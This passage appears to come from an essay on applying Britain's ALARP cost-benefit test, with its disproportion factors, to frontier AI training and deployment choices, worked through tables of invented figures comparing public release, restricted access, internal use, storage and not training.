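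In the worked example, a developer that trains by default and runs no trial loses 2 on average, while one that waits loses nothing. A poor trial can also mislead the first developer, since it may find no evidence of danger mainly because it is bad at detecting it. If the trial catches only 30% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 16.3% chance of being dangerous, just above the 16% at which the harm outweighs the benefit.

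A developer that waits by default can lose a lot when danger is unlikely. If the chance of danger is 5% instead of 20%, training has an expected result of 5.5, all of which the developer loses if it never trains the model. But waiting usually only delays training. If the trial in the original 20% case took six weeks and the delay reduced the model's value from 8 to 7.6, the expected result would still be about 2.8, far better than training without the trial.

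A stronger objection to waiting is that nobody can prove a model safe before it exists, so a rule requiring that proof would forbid all frontier training. The developer can avoid this by requiring evidence about its safeguards instead of the model's abilities. It can assume the model will be as dangerous as seems plausible, then check whether its sandboxes, monitoring and protection of the weights would be good enough. Staff can test most of these with existing models, although a more capable model may find weaknesses that those models missed.

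Training by default is reasonable when a model uses familiar methods and its forecast loss is close to that of a well-tested model. If a run would take a model into a loss range nobody has reached, such as the 0.68 to 0.7 where Pachocki expects unknown abilities to appear, the developer should wait until it has shown that its safeguards can handle a model much more capable than those it has tested.

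## How should an options analysis rank the options?

Ranking the options only by how much risk they remove always puts not training the model first, and ignores what the developer and its customers give up. The British test of what is reasonably practicable takes these losses into account, because a company may refuse a precaution if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The two approaches can produce very different rankings of the same options, as an example with invented figures shows.

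### Pathways and options in one table

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to offer a planned model as a public service, restrict access to approved users, use it only internally, store it unused after testing, or not train it. The table gives the expected harm from each option in billions of dollars. For each pathway, the developer multiplies the chance of each bad outcome by the damage it would do, then adds the results.

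| Pathway | Public service | Restricted access | Internal only | Stored unused | Not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Testing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Internal use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Approved users | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General public | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Storing the weights offline reduces the expected harm from theft but doesn't eliminate it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) uses expected cost to compare models that support engineering decisions. They say that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses its outputs. This is true of the weld-inspection software in their example, but a frontier model's weights can be worth stealing even if nobody uses its outputs.

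Under restricted access, no pathway contributes more than 3, but the pathways add up to 6.5. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to judge the combined risk.

The developer expects benefits worth 20 from a public service, 16 from restricted access and 8 from internal use alone. Training costs 2.

| Option | Benefit | Training cost | Expected harm | Net benefit |
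|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 20 | 2 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Restricted access | 16 | 2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Internal only | 8 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Stored unused | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Not trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricted access has the highest net benefit. The public service brings in 4 more than restricted access but causes 5 more in harm. *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, a UK government document, recommends this kind of analysis partly because it makes decisions about safety spending more consistent. But net benefit gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of benefit, while the British test gives harm more weight.

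### Disproportion factors

The disproportion factor is how many times larger a precaution's cost must be than the risk it removes before a company may refuse it. With a factor of 3, a company must be willing to spend up to $3 to remove $1 of expected harm.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected harm is about £9,300 at 2003 values. HSE thinks it is unlikely that spending more than 10 times the expected harm would be reasonable in this case. At 10 times, it might be reasonable to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

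The factors used in Britain come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a 2025 guide from the country's nuclear regulator, attributes them to John Locke, a former director general of HSE. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. HSE lists the same numbers as rules of thumb but has no formula for choosing between them, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance.

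Locke was talking about a power station, so his numbers are only a rough guide for AI. A frontier model mainly endangers the public, which would suggest a factor between 2 and 10, depending on how high the risk is. The example uses 3, near the lower end of that range. A developer that applied a factor of 10 to every remote risk might give up many useful models for very little safety. *Nuclear regulatory review 2025* (2025) names risk aversion as one of three fundamental causes of high costs and delays in the nuclear sector.

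### Why the search shouldn't stop at the first refusal

Restricted access is a natural starting point because it has the highest net benefit and because OpenAI and Anthropic already use it for their models' strongest cyber abilities. The next table compares it with each safer option.

| Move from restricted access to | Cost | Harm removed | Cost per dollar of harm removed | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
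| Internal only | 8 | 1 | $8 | May refuse |
| Stored unused | 16 | 5 | $3.20 | May refuse |
| Not trained | 14 | 6.5 | About $2.20 | Must accept |

Not training costs 14 instead of 16 because the developer saves the cost of the run.

A developer that considered the options one step at a time would start with internal use and reject it, because the benefit lost would be eight times the harm removed. It might then reject not training without assessing it, on the assumption that any stricter option must be even less reasonable. Internal use alone gives up half the benefit of restricted access, removes only about 15% of the harm, and leaves the risks from training, testing, internal use and theft. Not training gives up the other half of the benefit but also removes those risks.

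The risk an option removes depends only on the pathways it closes, but whether the option is reasonably practicable also depends on what the developer loses by closing them. In this example, sales to approved users bring in a lot of money and add little harm, so stopping them is poor value. A compromise between two options can therefore be worse value than either.

HSE avoids this mistake by comparing every option with the same starting point. The company must then choose the option with the lowest residual risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. ONR tells its inspectors to look for an analysis that begins with the safest option. In this case, both methods lead to not training the model.

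The developer must forgo training if the factor is above about 2.15, but may keep restricted access at a factor of 2. The example also assumes that nobody else builds a similar model. If more than about 28% of the removed risk returns through other developers' models (the replacement share), the developer may train the model even at a factor of 3.

### Include affordable precautions in the starting point

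The developer can also make restricted access safer. Suppose spending 2 on better security and monitoring would reduce the harm from theft from 3 to 1 and the harm from internal use from 2 to 1. Total harm would fall to 3.5, and the net benefit of restricted access would rise from 7.5 to 8.5. Not training would then mean giving up 12 to avoid 3.5 of harm, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1, so a developer using a factor of 3 could reject it.

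This result depends on comparing not training with the better-protected version of restricted access. Compared with the original version, not training costs only 2.2 times the harm it removes. HSE says that for an installation that hasn't been built, the starting point should be an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. The starting point should therefore include cheap, effective precautions. Otherwise, the analysis credits not training with removing harm that the developer could have removed for much less.

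The public service would be a poor starting point for the same reason. Compared with it, not training costs 18 and removes 11.5 of risk, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, so not training would be compulsory even at a factor of 2. But restricting access would remove 5 of that 11.5 at a cost of only 4.

For this reason, ONR expects companies to consider partial options and combinations. A developer can use better precautions to justify training only if they work and will be ready before the run starts. If it plans to introduce them later, the expected harm early in the model's life is still close to what it would be without them.

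### The answer changes once the model exists

Before the run, training the model and storing it is a worse option than not training it, because it costs 2 in training and causes 1.5 in harm. The only reason to prefer storage would be the chance to use the model later. That chance would have to be worth at least 3.5 more than the chance to train a model later, which the developer keeps if it doesn't train now.

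After the run, the developer has already spent the 2 and can't recover it. Moving from restricted access to storage then costs 16 and removes 5, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. That is above the factor of 3, so the developer is no longer required to hold the model back, even though a few months earlier it might have been required not to train the same model. A developer could therefore escape a demanding result by training before it does the analysis. It should do the analysis before pretraining and repeat it when it has test results.

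The case for refusing storage is also very weak, because its ratio of 3.2 is barely above the disproportion factor of 3. HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has used cautious figures throughout, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not convincing evidence that a precaution is unreasonable. Even the 8 to 1 ratio for internal use is not quite high enough by this standard, which requires at least 9 to 1.

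Once training and testing are over, the developer could also delete the model. The remaining harm under restricted access is then 6, and deleting every copy could remove nearly all of it at a cost of 16, or about 2.7 to 1, so the developer might have to delete a model that it would not have to store. At a factor of 3, this holds if deletion avoids at least a third of the theft risk that would remain in storage. The main drawback is that the developer can't reverse the deletion if better safeguards later make the model safe enough to use.

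### Internal deployment as an option of its own

Listing "withhold release" as a single option makes it easy to mix up the figures for internal use and storage. A developer might say that withholding the model costs 8, because the developer can still use it internally, and reduces risk by 5, because offline weights are hard to steal. That ratio of 1.6 to 1 would be attractive, but no option achieves it, because the low cost depends on using the model internally and the low risk depends on keeping it in storage.

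A company that gives internal deployment its own row also has to justify it by estimating its benefits and risks. Ziosi and colleagues say that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on release, and they cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no formal process for it.

In practice, internal deployment may need separate rows for uses such as AI research and ordinary software. If AI research accounted for 1.5 of the harm from internal use but only 2 of the benefit, the developer would have to give up that use at any factor above about 1.3, but could keep the rest.

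### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Most of the numbers in a real analysis would be guesses. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and great uncertainty, and to harms that are hard to price.

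Companies also have a reason to underestimate the harm. In the original example, with a factor of 3, the developer must forgo training only if the expected harm from restricted access is more than about 4.7. A developer that estimated 4.5 instead of 6.5 could go ahead, and outsiders would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into separate events and having different assessors estimate each one. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. No single assessor could then easily steer the result. Setting the limit on acceptable risk before the estimates come in would also help, because the company couldn't adjust the limit to fit them.

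The developer can also show how the answer changes over a range of estimates. This table multiplies every harm in the original example by the same factor.

| Harm compared with the original estimate | Best option on plain net benefit | Required option with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Public service | Restricted access |
| The same | Restricted access | Not trained |
| Three times | Not trained | Not trained |

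Internal-only use and storage never rank first in these cases. A developer can therefore rule them out for this model without knowing exactly how much harm to expect, unless its analysis omits something important, such as an unusually valuable internal use. A trial run may then narrow the range of expected harm enough to choose between the other options.

Di Francesco and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared a human inspector, an automated system and a combination in which the inspector checked the most serious defects the system found. They used a range of possible values for the error rates and the cost of failure. Their results include tipping points. If every defect were a gas pocket in the metal, for example, the combination would be the best choice once more than 82.4% of welds were sound. If every defect were a crack, the figure would be 87.2%. An engineer only needs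 to know whether the share of sound welds is above or below these levels, not its exact value.

British regulators don't let companies rely on numbers alone. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says a company's argument should mainly explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. The same limit is sensible for AI. A ratio calculated from guesses is a poor substitute for explaining in words why a developer rejected the option of not training the model.

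### What if the harm could be unlimited?

A likely accident and a very unlikely disaster can have the same expected harm. The 3 for theft could stand for a 30% chance of $10 billion in damage or a one-in-a-million chance of $3,000 trillion. Few people would treat these as equivalent. HSE says that society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one person each. Koessler and colleagues describe a strict version of this idea in the Dutch nuclear industry, where the acceptable probability of an accident is a hundred times lower if it would kill ten times as many people.

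Human extinction is a harder case. Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem, because a company could still deploy the model if the cost of further precautions were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to any reduction in the risk. The developer also couldn't rank restricted access against storage, because the expected harm from both would be infinite.

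Even if the analysis puts a finite value on everyone's lives, one guess would still decide the result. In its 2003 checklist, HSE values preventing one death at about £1.3 million. For 8 billion people, that comes to roughly £11,000 trillion, not counting everyone who would have been born later. The $14 billion cost of not training would then be worth paying to remove about a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

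A better approach is to set a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe and apply it before comparing costs. Some industries use two limits. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the usual test of gross disproportion applies. HSE (1988) published guidance on tolerable nuclear risk after Sir Frank Layfield's report on the Sizewell B inquiry recommended it. According to HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk.

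With a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe, the developer doesn't have to put a price on human extinction. It rejects every option above the ceiling, then uses the disproportion factor to choose between the rest. It still has to estimate the chance, and somebody has to choose the ceiling. Even established industries disagree about where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They argue that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies to set such limits, which seems right when most of the people at risk have no say in the company's decisions.

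### Who pays, and who is at risk?

An AI developer receives much of the benefit from its model, while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose the developer in the example received all the benefit but only a tenth of the harm. It would gain about 16.9 from the public service and 13.4 from restricted access, so it would prefer the public service, even though restricted access is better for society as a whole.

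The British test partly corrects for this because it weighs the full harm to workers and the public against only the company's own costs. ONR accepts lost profit as one of these costs, but doesn't consider whether the company can afford the precaution. A developer therefore couldn't justify going ahead with a model just because it needed the revenue to survive.

Leaving out losses to other people can go too far in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the 16 from restricted access goes to customers, for example because they find security flaws sooner. The company's own loss from not training the model is then only 8 − 2 = 6, which is less than the 6.5 of harm removed. The company would have to forgo training at any factor of 1 or more, although customers would lose another 8. A developer should show both versions of the calculation. The society-wide version is a better guide to whether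 the model is worth training, and comparing it with the company's own version shows how far the company's incentives differ from the public interest.

A total can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. A model might slightly benefit millions of customers while putting one hospital's patients in serious danger. HSE therefore has companies assess the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard. An AI developer could similarly assess the risk to people who use essential services but will never use the model.

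### Which choices can the developer undo?

A developer that doesn't train a model this year can still train it next year, but it can't recover stolen weights. The figures in the example don't include the value of keeping options open, so they understate the value of not training for a developer that may change its mind.

HSE distinguishes between lost production and deferred production. If an oil company stops a platform for safety work, the oil stays in the ground and the company can sell it later, so HSE counts only the lost interest and some extra running costs. Delaying a frontier model falls between the two, because the developer can still sell the model later, but competitors may have caught up by then and some of the revenue will be permanently lost.

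Suppose waiting a year before training costs 3, and better safeguards developed in that time halve the harm from restricted access to 3.25. The net benefit is 16 − 2 − 3 − 3.25 = 7.75, slightly more than the 7.5 from starting now. The difference is much larger if the developer applies a disproportion factor of 3, which triples the weight given to harm. Waiting then scores 1.25 and starting now scores −5.5, compared with 0 for not training.

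In this case, the best option is to delay training. But at a factor of 3, delaying is better than never training the model only if the safeguards developed during the year reduce the harm by at least 44%. This is a demanding target, so a developer that delays a run should say in advance which safeguards it expects to improve and by how much.

Koessler and colleagues also recommend a wider margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. In an options analysis, this would justify a higher disproportion factor for theft than for a short service failure, even if their expected costs were the same.

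### Choosing without probabilities

Some methods don't require the developer to estimate how likely each outcome is. Ziosi and colleagues mention one called Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option in many possible futures and judge the results by several measures of success. The method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

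In a very simple version, the model is either harmless or dangerous enough to cause five times the harm in the original table. The first two columns of figures show each option's net benefit in these two futures. The last shows its largest regret, which is the most the developer could lose by choosing that option instead of the best one for the future that happens.

| Option | Harmless model | Dangerous model | Largest regret |
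|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 18 | −39.5 | 39.5 |
| Restricted access | 14 | −18.5 | 18.5 |
| Internal only | 6 | −21.5 | 21.5 |
| Stored unused | −2 | −9.5 | 20 |
| Not trained | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here means not training the model. It is too cautious for general use, because it would rule out any model that could do more harm than good in some imaginable future, however valuable the model was likely to be.

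Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. It also counts the benefits lost by giving up a model that would have been harmless. Not training still ranks first, but narrowly, with a largest regret of 18 compared with 18.5 for restricted access. If a dangerous model caused four times the original harm instead of five times, restricted access would rank first because its largest regret would fall to 12. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely the dangerous future is, but still has to decide how bad a future to include.

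Waiting a year does better than any of the five options if it halves the harm. The developer would gain 11 from a harmless model and lose 5.25 from a dangerous one, so its largest regret would be 7. Waiting beats not training under this rule if the harm falls by more than about 11%. If safeguards did not improve during the year, the largest regret would be 21.5, and not training would be the better choice.
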